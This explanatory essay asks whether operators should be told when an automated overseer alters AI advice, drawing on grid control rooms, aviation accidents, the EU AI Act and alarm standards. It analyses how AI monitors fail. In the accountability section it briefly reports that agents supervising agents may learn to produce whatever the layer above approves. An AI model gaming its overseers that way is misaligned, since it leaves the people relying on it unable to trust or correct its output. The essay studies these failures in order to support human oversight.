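# Should operators be told when an automated overseer has altered AI advice?

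## What it means for an overseer to alter AI advice

AI systems now advise people who run power grids, treat patients and write software. For some of these systems, an automated overseer checks the advice and can block, rewrite or replace it before anyone reads it. Deciding whether to tell the person acting on the advice about the change involves both screen design and psychology, and few researchers have tested the question directly.

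For example, an operator in the control room of an electricity transmission grid sees that the northern line is carrying too much power and asks an AI assistant what to do. The assistant recommends taking a neighbouring line out of service, which would push the power onto other routes. Before this advice reaches her screen, a safety filter tests it in a simulation of the grid and finds that the coastal line would overload. The filter replaces it with advice to reduce the output of a power station. The operator sees only the replacement, and nothing on the screen shows that the assistant recommended something else.

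The *operator* here is the person who receives the advice and acts on it. The grid company that installed the system is the *deployer*, the assistant is the *adviser* and the safety filter is the *overseer*. An *alteration* is any change the overseer makes to the advice, and a *notice* is any message telling the operator about it. Some AI companies instead call the deploying business the "operator", and the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, lists both providers and deployers as "operators" under the EU's AI Act. "Deployer" is less ambiguous. According to the European Commission's *Recital 13* page, in the Act it means a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes.

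The operator keeps the final decision and can reject the advice she reads. Human dispatchers have the same authority when they use GAIA, a language model for grid dispatch that *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes as explicitly advisory. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the choices of an air-traffic controller in a similar position: accept the recommendation, override it, modify it, ask a pilot or supervisor to verify it, or switch off some AI functions for a while. Below, "override" always means a human's rejection of a recommendation. The overseer alters advice before the operator sees it, so she cannot override the original recommendation if it never reached her.

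*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a system close to the one in the scene. A checking layer sits between a language model and a simulated copy of the Greek transmission network. The model may refer to figures only by labels, which the layer fills in from the simulation's results. If the model types a number itself or cites a label that does not exist, the layer withholds the whole answer and delivers a standard summary of the results instead. The layer did this in 4 of the 331 runs that ended in an answer. The outcome of the check goes to a side panel on the dashboard and to an audit log. Software scored these runs, with no grid operator at the screen, so they show how often such a layer steps in, not how people respond.

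### Kinds of alteration

The bluntest way to alter AI advice is to block it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a filter that Amazon's cloud business offers to companies building on language models. When the filter blocks an answer, the reader sees a preset message instead. The filter can also remove only part of an answer. In summaries of customer-service conversations, it replaces personal details with tags such as {NAME}.

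An overseer can also rewrite advice. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a feature, still in preview, that compares a model's text with its source documents and corrects what does not match. In Microsoft's example, a patient's name is Kevin in the model's summary but Jane in the source, so the software changes it to Jane.

Substituting a safer action, as in the control room, changes what the operator will do, not just how the advice is worded. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, designed an overseer of this kind for language models because blocking an action is sometimes dangerous. For example, if an AI driver refuses to answer when the car is heading for an obstacle, the car will crash because nothing is steering it.

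Finally, the overseer can pass the request to another model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automated checks run on every request to Opus 5, and when they flag certain cybersecurity requests, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. The checks cover files and search results as well as what the user typed, so a user can trigger the switch without writing anything suspect.

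Some of these alterations are easier to detect than others. A blocked answer is easy to notice, and a tag like {NAME} shows where text was removed. A corrected name or a substituted action reads like any other advice, as does an unlabeled answer from another model. The dispute over notices is mostly about alterations that operators couldn't otherwise see.

### How a simple overseer works

Engineers built overseers for aircraft and other machines long before anyone attached one to a language model. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe the usual design in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A monitor tracks the state of the system and the action that the main controller proposes. Decision logic then tests the action and lets it through unaltered unless it fails, in which case a backup action replaces it.

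Let *x* be the current state of the grid, *u* the action the adviser proposes, and *F(x, u)* the state a simulation predicts would result from *u*. Let *S* be the set of safe states and *b* the backup action. The overseer delivers *u* if *F(x, u)* is in *S*, and otherwise delivers *b*.

Most of the difficulty is in defining *S*. Hobbs and colleagues count a state as safe only if some available action can keep the system within its limits from then on. A state can fail this test even if every line is within its limits now, just as a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. Pandya and colleagues found the same problem in simulated driving with language models. An overseer that tested only whether the next action would cause a crash stepped in too late for a recovery to work. Their own overseer, trained on the later consequences of each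 action, brought more of the simulated cars safely to their goal.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that, instead of switching to a fixed backup, choose the permitted action closest to the original by minimising the squared distance between the two. Such a filter might keep the adviser's plan for the northern line but reduce one quantity in it. This changes the plan less than replacing it entirely, but the operator would find the change harder to spot unaided.

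When an overseer filters a machine's commands, they go straight to the motors, so a guarantee about the command also covers what happens next. In the control room, the overseer's output is advice to a person, who may misread it, doubt it or do something else. Making the advice on the screen safe therefore doesn't guarantee that the grid will be safe.

The overseer can fail by changing advice that was right (an *unwarranted alteration*) or by letting wrong advice through (a *missed error*). Engineers call these false alarms and missed detections, and how many of each a designer should accept depends on how much harm each does. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, where failing to detect a person in the doorway is far worse than reopening for nobody, since passengers can nearly always take the stairs if the doors keep reopening.

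The Greek grid system produced both false alarms and missed errors. In a test of 132 runs, its checking layer replaced two of the model's answers. One contained a figure with no support in the data, and the other contained a correct figure that the model had copied out instead of citing by label. When Mylonas and colleagues switched the check off, the unsupported figure got through, but 120 runs succeeded at their task instead of 119. When they left the check on and gave the model raw data instead of summaries, the layer withheld 60 of 132 answers, only 9 of which contained unsupported figures. The layer checks how a number got into the answer, which is only a proxy for whether the advice is good. It misses errors for the same reason. In the main trial, 18 runs failed to give the facts the task required, and the check cannot have caught more than four of them because it fired only four times.

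The overseer may also be right to reject the advice but replace it with something bad. An operator who reads "reduce the output of the power station" therefore depends on the overseer's backup advice as well as on its test for rejecting advice.

### What telling involves

"Telling the operator" bundles together several decisions that a deployer can make separately.

A notice can report only that a change took place, or it can also give the reason or include the original text. Under Anthropic's arrangement, the user sees a notice that the model switched and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. According to documentation by UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, when a fallback model answers a request sent through Anthropic's programming interface, the interface does not report which category of rule caused the refusal. A deployer would therefore not have the reason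 to pass on to its operators.

Overseers also differ in who receives their reports. AWS offers a "detect" setting under which the filter changes nothing and reports what it found only in a technical record, so that developers can see how often it would have intervened. Anthropic's programming interface sends the refusal to the deployer's software, which the deployer can set to retry automatically on another model. The deployer then decides whether to tell the person at the screen. In the control room, an engineer reviewing the logs might know about every alteration without the operator being told of any.

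An operator can learn that advice was altered when it arrives, on request, or in a report at the end of the shift. Designers of one collision-avoidance system for fighter aircraft wrote separate requirements for notifying the pilot and for recording data. A record made for later review helps whoever maintains the overseer, but it comes too late to help an operator who has already acted.

The last decision is how insistent the notice should be. It can be a grey line under the advice or a box that the operator must click away. It can also stop the work. If Anthropic's users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they choose what to do. A small test by Pandya and colleagues suggests that emphasis can matter a good deal. Their overseer wrote advice for a simulated driver, played by another language model. The driver reached the goal safely in 84.9 per cent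 of runs, but in 53.3 per cent when the researchers told it to heed only advice that seemed particularly urgent. A language model is a poor substitute for a human driver, so the size of the drop probably does not apply to control rooms, but the direction is plausible.

### Trust, reliance and error

Arguments about notices usually concern their effect on trust, a word that covers more than one thing. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behavior. An operator can trust a system but ignore its advice, or distrust it but follow its advice because she has no time to do anything else. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from wrong advice and act accordingly.

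*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable a system is in the case at hand. With an overseer in place, the operator has two systems to calibrate to, the adviser alone and the adviser with the overseer. She may have a fair idea of how good the finished advice is but no idea how good the adviser would be alone, which she will want to know if the overseer fails.

Over-reliance can cause two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, the operator does something wrong because the system advised it, as when she cuts the power station's output although another display shows that this will leave a city short of power. In an *error of omission*, she fails to do something necessary because no system prompted her, as when the coastal line starts to overheat and she waits for a warning that never comes. Researchers call the underlying tendency to defer to machines *automation bias*. *Reframing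 AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that a human check stops working as a safety measure once the human treats the AI's suggestion as effectively beyond challenge.

Many studies measure trust by questionnaire, which cannot show whether people catch errors. Suppose an operator receives ten recommendations, nine right and one wrong, and accepts them all. If she then rates the system as about ninety per cent reliable, her trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but she has missed the error. A notice might raise or lower her trust score without helping her catch it. The important measure is how often she rejects wrong recommendations and keeps right ones, but few experiments report it. Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results and found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Novices took part in 20 of these, so the findings may not apply well to trained grid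 operators.

All of this assumes that somebody can establish which advice was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibration makes sense only for well-defined problems, where the goals and possible outcomes are known and there is a correct answer to compare against. Some problems in the control room are well-defined and others are not. A good simulation can settle whether the coastal line would overload. But people may not agree, even afterwards, on whether it was wiser to cut a power station's output immediately or wait ten minutes for the wind to drop, and then nobody can say for certain whether the overseer's alteration was warranted.

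The grid company in the scene could adopt one of four policies. It can tell the operator every time the overseer alters a recommendation, so that she always knows whether she is reading the adviser's own advice. It can tell her only when the alteration leaves her something to do, and log the rest. It can correct the advice without telling her, on the view that the overseer is there to spare her both the error and the distraction. Or it can show her the original and altered recommendations together and let her choose.

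## The case for telling operators every time

The case for telling operators about every alteration predates AI advisers and comes from aviation, where crews sometimes discovered only in an emergency what their automatic systems had been doing. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman gave the argument its best-known form in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989). He thought the machines in high-risk industries worked well in normal conditions but gave people too little feedback, and he disputed the common view that these industries had automated too much. When an autopilot compensates for a fault, it keeps the aircraft level, so the flight looks normal to the crew. The fault can grow until the autopilot can no longer correct for it, and the crew then take over an aircraft in trouble without knowing how it got there.

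### China Airlines Flight 006

Norman's first example was a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the flight from recorder data and interviews. The details below come from the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, nearly ten hours after take-off, when it met light turbulence. An automatic system reduced the thrust of all four engines to hold the speed steady, then increased it again at about 10:11. The outer right engine did not respond, and the imbalance pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot had no connection to the rudder, so it could counter the pull only with the wing panels that control roll. For the next minute and a half it kept the wings roughly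 level by holding the control wheel six to ten degrees to the left.

At 10:12:42 the engine stopped producing power altogether. The flight engineer told the captain, who ordered a restart, although the aircraft was 11,000 feet above the highest altitude at which a restart could be expected to work. The 747 began to slow down, and the autopilot turned the control wheel further and further left to keep the wings level, until it reached its limit of about 22 degrees. Until about 10:14 the heading drifted by only four degrees. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed, and his main display showed the wings level or very nearly level.

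At about 10:14:30 the captain took the autopilot out of the mode that was holding the altitude. By then the aircraft had banked 20 degrees to the right and was still rolling. Twenty seconds later he disengaged the autopilot completely, to get the nose down faster, and only then noticed the bank, which had passed 45 degrees. The 747 rolled further, nosed over and fell into cloud. The crew became disoriented and thought their instruments had failed. The captain regained control at 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

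The crew knew about the engine for at least two minutes before they lost control, but they didn't know how much the autopilot was correcting for it. Norman was therefore not quite right to count this among the cases in which a crew was unaware of the developing problem. The distinction matters for the design of notices, because the captain already knew about the fault, but a message about the correction might have prevented the loss of control. Likewise, an operator in a control room can know that the northern line is overloaded without knowing that her assistant keeps getting the remedy wrong.

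The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor and made no recommendations. The captain had been trained to correct with the rudder and take the aircraft off autopilot, and he had more than three minutes to do it. But the NTSB also found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The facts are consistent with blaming either the captain or the autopilot's design, and the choice depends on whether a designer should count on a tired captain to follow the manual.

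### Available information and noticed information

The crew of Flight 006 could have seen what the autopilot was doing, because it moved the same control wheel that they used, and the wheel was sitting more than 20 degrees to the left in front of them. Norman conceded this point but answered it with another incident, which a captain had reported to a confidential NASA scheme in 1987. A second officer noticed that the fuel gauge for one tank was falling although the engines were drawing on a different tank. He didn't know why, but he mentioned it. The captain sent him to look out of a cabin window, and then saw that the control wheel was cocked to the right, which neither pilot had noticed before. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft started to roll. Fuel was pouring out of a wing, and the autopilot had been quietly balancing the difference in weight.

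Norman later took part in an informal re-run of the incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer again missed the position of the wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident. This was one run and not an experiment, but it suggests a weakness in the compromise of recording alterations only in a side panel, like the one in the Greek grid system. Operators could miss them there, much as the crew missed the turned wheel.

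Norman asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would have started asking questions.

The same thing could happen slowly with an overseer. Suppose the safety filter replaces the assistant's advice once a week in spring, once a shift in June and once an hour in August, because the grid has changed and the assistant hasn't kept up. The advice on the screen stays good all summer, so an operator who isn't told about the alterations sees an assistant that is always right. Then a fault occurs that the filter's simulation does not model. The assistant gets it wrong, and the filter lets the error through to an operator who has seen months of good advice and has every reason to accept it. In a later essay, Norman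 wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is mostly complete, because supervisors who have watched it work for hundreds of hours become complacent.

None of this fully justifies a notice for *every* alteration, and Norman did not ask for one. An autopilot makes corrections constantly, and he wanted it to report when it was correcting more than usual. His example of how not to inform people was the overuse of alarms, and he complained that existing attempts at feedback either left out too much or nagged like a back-seat driver. He wanted something like the ordinary talk of a good crew, but admitted that nobody knew how to build it. Part of that difficulty has gone, because an overseer that logs its alterations can easily count them and a language model can put the result into a sentence. It is still hard to decide when that sentence is worth an operator's attention.

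A better argument for telling operators every time comes from a case that Norman used for a different purpose. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod. The first officer told the captain that they were too low but got no answer, because the captain was incapacitated and may already have been dead. But the captain, who was also president of the airline, hardly ever answered such calls, so the first officer could learn nothing from his silence.

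Partial notices have the same defect. If the overseer marks only some of its alterations, the operator cannot tell whether an unmarked recommendation is the assistant's own, as she could if it marked them all. Suppose the overseer alters one recommendation in twenty and the operator is told about half of these. Then one in 39 of the unmarked recommendations has been altered. That proportion rises as the assistant gets worse, which is when she would most like to know which ones were altered. People who favour selective notices can reply that she doesn't need to know who wrote a good recommendation. That reply works if she only ever has to judge the advice in front of her, but less well if she also has to form a view of the assistant.

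### Billings on command

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). Because the pilot bears final responsibility for the safety of a flight, he argued, the pilot must be in command. To command effectively, she must be involved in the operation, and to be involved she must be informed. Without information, Billings wrote, a commander's decisions approach randomness. He thought the crew of Flight 006 had become too remote from what their machines were doing.

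Billings also criticised a practice that looks much like telling operators only when they must act. Most aircraft systems of his time informed the pilot only when duplicate units disagreed or a failure was bad enough to disable a function, and the pilot was then usually supposed to take over. He objected that people cannot take over without delay unless they already know what the system has been doing, so they need to follow its work as it happens.

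The same point applies in the control room. Suppose the filter breaks down and the operator receives her first ever notice, which tells her to check the assistant's advice herself. She has never seen one of its mistakes. A colleague who had read forty notices, each with the original advice attached, might know that the assistant tends to overlook the coastal line, and would look there first.

Billings also had a rule that control automation should never fail silently. Pilots get both a light and a sound when an autopilot disconnects. When an overseer stops checking, the advice on the screen looks the same as before, so telling operators about that failure matters more than telling them about any single alteration.

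Billings was more cautious about minor events. He thought too much information could be at least as dangerous as too little. He left open whether a system with backups should announce a partial failure, and suggested that the answer might depend on how much redundancy remained. An error that the overseer catches is much like a partial failure in a system with a backup, so by his test the operator's need to hear about it depends on what protection is left behind the overseer. In the control room, the only protection left may be the operator's own judgement, which favours telling her.

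### What pilots knew about MCAS

People knew least in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal surface on the tail to lower the nose. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. They could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

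Airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed until after the first 737 MAX crash. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, reports that Boeing rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS and that references to the system were removed from the pilots' materials.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the two crashes that followed. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the same sequence began on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

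A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight, with the same fault, and landed safely. The aircraft trimmed itself nose-down several times before they noticed what it was doing. The captain cut the power to the trim motor, restored it, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut the power again for the rest of the flight. He had worked out by experiment that something was moving the tail, which he could have learned from a notice in the first ten seconds.

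The Ethiopian crash complicates this, because knowing about the remedy did not save the crew. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to cut the power to the trim and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutoff switches, and the flight recorder suggests that they used them. But the nose was already too far down, the power to the trim seems to have come back on, and MCAS acted again.

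The NTSB's main finding complicates the case for more notices. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and respond immediately, and it tested this in a simulator by producing the movement alone. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Ethiopian crew also had a general caution alert. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response, and asked for designs that point crews to the most important action.

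An MCAS light would have added another signal to that cockpit, but it would have been the only one showing what was pushing the nose down. The NTSB said when it published the recommendations that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, so its work can't show which effect would have been larger. A grid emergency could produce the same conflict, because an assistant is more likely to make mistakes in unusual conditions, and its overseer would then send the most notices during an alarm flood.

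A deployer can explain in training that an overseer exists and how it works, or it can report each intervention as it happens. Boeing failed to do the first with the MAX, so the crashes are strong evidence for telling operators that an overseer exists, but much weaker evidence for telling them about each alteration.

### Überlingen and the controller's screen

In the collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, the missing information was a machine's instruction to somebody else. On 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at 36,000 feet. According to the 2004 report by the German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, a controller in Zurich who was working two stations alone noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, known as TCAS, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb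 and the Boeing to descend.

These instructions were compatible with each other but contradicted the controller's, and his screen did not show them. He repeated his order. The Tupolev's crew obeyed him, the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, and both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board. The Boeing's crew had reported their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller was busy with another aircraft and missed it. The Tupolev's crew never told him about their instruction to climb. Eleven years earlier, Billings had written that each element of a system must know the others' intent, and that this knowledge becomes less certain in emergencies.

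The BFU attributed the collision to the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow him against TCAS. It also named underlying causes, the staffing in Zurich and the poor integration of TCAS into the rest of aviation, but not a missing display. One possible remedy was to send TCAS instructions to controllers' screens automatically, which the BFU recommended developing. The other was a firm rule that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) tightened its rules in that direction. Such a rule determines which instruction pilots should follow without requiring that the controller be informed.

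EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, studied the first remedy in a project called FARADS. Supporters of the remedy argued that pilots in the middle of an avoidance manoeuvre report it late, unclearly or not at all. They said a controller who could see the instruction would not contradict it and could start moving other traffic out of the way. Opponents replied that the message takes time to reach the screen, which matters when the whole encounter lasts half a minute. They also worried that it would distract controllers or tempt them to intervene.

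There was also a legal difficulty. Under ICAO's procedures, a controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft from the traffic around it once the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow a TCAS instruction, or once the pilot reports the instruction. A message on a screen meets neither condition, so it could leave a controller who knows about the manoeuvre unsure whether he should still direct the aircraft.

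EUROCONTROL's work found evidence that the display was feasible, and controllers in its simulations thought it most useful when the pilot's report was late, missing or wrong. Some national services show TCAS instructions on controllers' screens, but ICAO does not require this, and the pilot's radio call is still the standard procedure. Aviation did not settle on telling the controller every time, even after a collision that killed 71 people and with a plausible technical fix.

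### Who answers for the decision

Another argument for notices would hold even if they prevented no accidents. The operator answers for what she does, and she can't account for it properly if she doesn't know who shaped the advice. Suppose she reduces the power station's output and a city loses power. When an inquiry asks why she did it, she replies that the assistant recommended it, but according to the log, the assistant recommended something else. She answered honestly but misled the inquiry, because she didn't know the overseer had changed the advice.

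The FAA's human factors design standard, which cites Billings, is based on the same idea. It calls for automated systems to keep users informed of their mode, intent, function and output, and it forbids removing the user from command, partly because the user is ultimately responsible for the task. Some AI companies' public commitments to honesty also support telling operators.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, applies the argument to AI agents that do delegated work. Many forms of human oversight require a person only to approve or reject an output, which someone can do without understanding it. The problem gets worse when agents supervise other agents, because each layer may learn to produce what the layer above will approve, and the errors compound unnoticed. Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice come with the condition that would have reversed it, stated so that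 a third party can test it.

On this argument, a notice to a control room operator should explain why the advice was altered. "Altered for safety" gives her nothing to check. If the notice reads "Replaced because the original would load the coastal line to 112 per cent of its limit", she can check the reason against what she knows, and she may know that engineers raised the limit that morning. The explanation lets her catch an unwarranted alteration and lets a later inquiry see what information she was given.

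Lumbroso illustrates the alternative with criminal sentencing in Virginia. For some defendants, judges saw a ticked box recommending punishment other than prison, and within the permitted range they did not have to explain why they followed or ignored the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac, whose study Lumbroso cites, found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. The pattern appeared only in aggregate statistics, because no single decision carried a reason anyone could examine. Lumbroso adds that the study does not show that written reasons would have narrowed the gap. His examples of good delegation come mostly from his own projects, and he offers them as illustrations. His argument is about what accountability consists of and leaves open whether notices improve decisions.

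An operator needs to know that the advice was altered before she decides what to do. A log is therefore not enough, although an inquiry could later use it to correct her account.

A harder objection is that people routinely answer for decisions without seeing every draft of the advice behind them. A language model may consider and discard several plans before it writes one down, and nobody thinks the operator must hear about each. On this view, it shouldn't matter if a second program did the discarding. The best answer is that the overseer is tested separately and can fail in different ways, and that the deployer can change it or switch it off without changing the adviser. Where that is true, the operator is relying on a second system without knowing it. The objection is much stronger where a company sells the adviser and overseer as a single product and tests them only together.

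Notices can also shift responsibility onto operators. Once a deployer has told an operator about an alteration, it can claim that she should have checked it, even if she had only 20 seconds. A deployer that relies on the responsibility argument therefore owes her the time and means to check.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law comes close to adopting this argument. The relevant duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. The Act's recitals describe such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people. That description fits the overseer in the control room better than the assistant, whose status is debatable.

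Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, including events that help to identify risks. A log of alterations would serve that purpose, but the article does not require anyone to show it to the operator. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and human oversight arrangements. A provider would struggle to write honest instructions without mentioning the overseer, but this information goes to the deployer, not the operator.

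Article 14 is the most promising provision for someone who wants notices. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and decide to disregard it. An operator could argue that she can't monitor an assistant if a filter removes its mistakes before she sees them. The grid company could reply that the "system" is the assistant and the filter together, that its output is the final recommendation, and that she is free to reject it. The company's reading is closer to the article's wording, though the operator's better fits its purpose.

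Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system works, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must also inform workers before using a high-risk system to which those workers will be subject. This notice tells workers once that the system exists, which is what Boeing failed to tell its pilots. None of the four articles requires a notice for each alteration or forbids silent correction.

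The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Under amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as electricity supply. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

### How far the aviation cases carry over

In the aviation cases that involved automation, the automation either moved an aircraft's controls or contradicted a human instruction. None involved a machine editing another machine's advice, and this difference weakens some parts of the argument more than others.

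On Flight 006 the physical problem grew while the autopilot hid it. Rejected advice does not build up in this way. If the filter discards a plan to take a line out of service, the line stays in service and the grid is no worse off. But the assistant's error rate can grow, as in the example of the summer above. Norman's argument therefore gives more direct support for telling the operator about the trend than for telling her about each case. A weekly count of rejections might provide most of the benefit.

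The handover is also less abrupt. The captain of Flight 006 took control of a rolling aircraft the moment he disconnected the autopilot. An operator whose overseer fails receives unfiltered advice, but she still decides whether to follow it, and she may have minutes to decide or a colleague to ask. MCAS acted on the aircraft against the pilots' efforts, whereas a grid operator can decline a bad substitute. This freedom is less useful if she has no reason to doubt the advice, and a notice is one of the few things that would give her a reason.

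Überlingen seems the least similar case, because the danger there came from two instructions in force at once, which different people obeyed. An overseer normally leaves only one, but the original advice can survive in the assistant's record of the conversation. For example, an operator might read that she should reduce the power station's output, then ask the assistant how long to keep the measure in place. If the assistant's record still contains its original recommendation about the neighbouring line, it will answer about the line while she is thinking about the power station. A notice would help her spot the confusion, but correcting the assistant's record would prevent it without taking any of her attention.

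## The case for telling operators only when they must act

Engineers who design control rooms treat an operator's attention as scarce. Their rule is that an alarm should sound only if the operator must act on it soon. If a deployer applied the same rule to an overseer, the operator would be told about an alteration only when she had to act on it, and other alterations would go into a log.

An engineer who takes this view can agree with Norman that silent automation is dangerous and still object to messages that require no action. The operator has to read such a message to find out that she can ignore it, and she isn't watching the grid while she reads.

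The rule comes from refineries, chemical plants and power stations. It was written for equipment and measurements, not edits to advice, and the standards behind it probably don't formally cover an electricity transmission control room. Its reasoning therefore applies to the grid operator better than its exact numbers do.

### What counts as an alarm

Two standards define an alarm. The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body, publishes ISA-18.2 in the United States, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted it into an international standard, IEC 62682. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) reproduces the definition, in which an alarm is a sound or visible signal that alerts the operator to faulty equipment, a process that has strayed from where it should be, or another "abnormal condition requiring a timely response".

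*Alarm Management*, a guide from the safety consultancy exida, explains what each part of the definition excludes. There must be a signal, so a limit that only triggers an automatic adjustment or writes to a log is not an alarm. The signal must be meant for the operator, not for a manager or a maintenance technician. It must indicate a problem, which rules out a message that a valve has closed during normal operation. Finally, the operator must need to respond promptly, with a defined action that corrects the condition. ISA added the word "timely" only in 2016, to match the IEC's text, according to exida's *New version of ISA 18.2 alarm management standard is released* (2016).

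Exida lists the standards' names for messages that fail this test. An *alert* reports an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but does not qualify as an alarm, such as a filter that needs changing this week. A *prompt* needs a timely response but is part of normal operation, as when the system waits for the operator to authorise the next step. A *notice* needs no timely response, and might report that an automated sequence has finished. In the debate about overseers, "notice" has a broader meaning, and a message about an alteration could be an alarm, an alert, a prompt or a notice in the standards' sense.

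Most messages from an overseer would probably not be alarms. The grid company's safety filter relies on simulation, and ISA notes that messages from model-based prediction are often alerts, partly because they are not immediately urgent.

But operators can still receive messages that aren't alarms. Exida complains that companies use the alarm list to tell operators everything, which companies could fix by putting the other messages somewhere else. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) covers alerts, prompts and notices for operators as well as for other staff. The standards therefore give much stronger support for withholding alarms that require no action than for withholding every message that requires none. A deployer who cites them to justify saying nothing about routine alterations is claiming more than they support.

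The definition above comes from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*, and a later edition may have changed it. Sources conflict on whether the 2016 edition is still current. It is the latest on ISA's own list of its alarm standards, but the American National Standards Institute's shop marks it as "historical" without naming a successor, and a Norwegian shop's entry for ISA's standard mentions a new edition without identifying it. ISA had begun work on a third revision by the end of 2022. The international standard is easier to date. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) is the second edition and follows ISA's 2016 text, and its contents are set to stay fixed until 2027.

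### Alarm rationalisation

Engineers decide which alarms should exist in a review called *alarm rationalisation*. For each proposed alarm, a team writes down the likely cause, the consequence if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long she has to do it. The team also sets the alarm's priority and the threshold at which it sounds. If nobody can name an action for the operator to take, the team drops the alarm.

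The time available matters as much as the action. The IEC divides the operator's part into detecting the problem, diagnosing it and responding. The plant then takes time to react, so an alarm is useful only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(respond) + *t*(plant) < *t*(available),

where *t*(available) is the time between the alarm and the harm. If a tank will overflow in eight minutes and its inlet valve takes six to close, the operator has less than two minutes to notice, understand and act. The safety engineer Foord, in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*, describes a power station that got this badly wrong. To protect a pipe that could become dangerously brittle within seconds of a temperature drop, it relied on a motorised valve that took many minutes to close.

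Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applies the same two tests: every alarm should have a defined response, and operators should have enough time to carry it out.

The action has to be a real one, because the team could justify a notice for any alteration by writing "check whether the overseer was right" in the action column. Such a step can also delay the response. Foord reports that during the first Channel Tunnel fire, in 1996, the operators' defined response to the fire alarm began with checking that the alarm was not false. This contributed to a significant delay before anyone told the train driver, and the official report recommended removing the step.

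### Three alterations under review

Suppose a refinery uses an AI assistant and an automated overseer, and a team must decide which of the overseer's alterations to tell the operator about. The team's worksheet for three alterations might look like this.

| | Wording fix | Changed valve setting | Blocked shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the overseer did** | Replaced a pump's nickname with its official label | Changed "open the cooling valve to 40 per cent" to "60 per cent" | Removed advice to shut the unit down |
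| **Cause** | The assistant copied the operators' slang | The assistant used yesterday's flow rate | The assistant saw pressure rising, but the overseer judged the sensor faulty |
| **Consequence if the operator isn't told** | None | None, if 60 per cent is safe | If the sensor is right, the pressure goes on rising |
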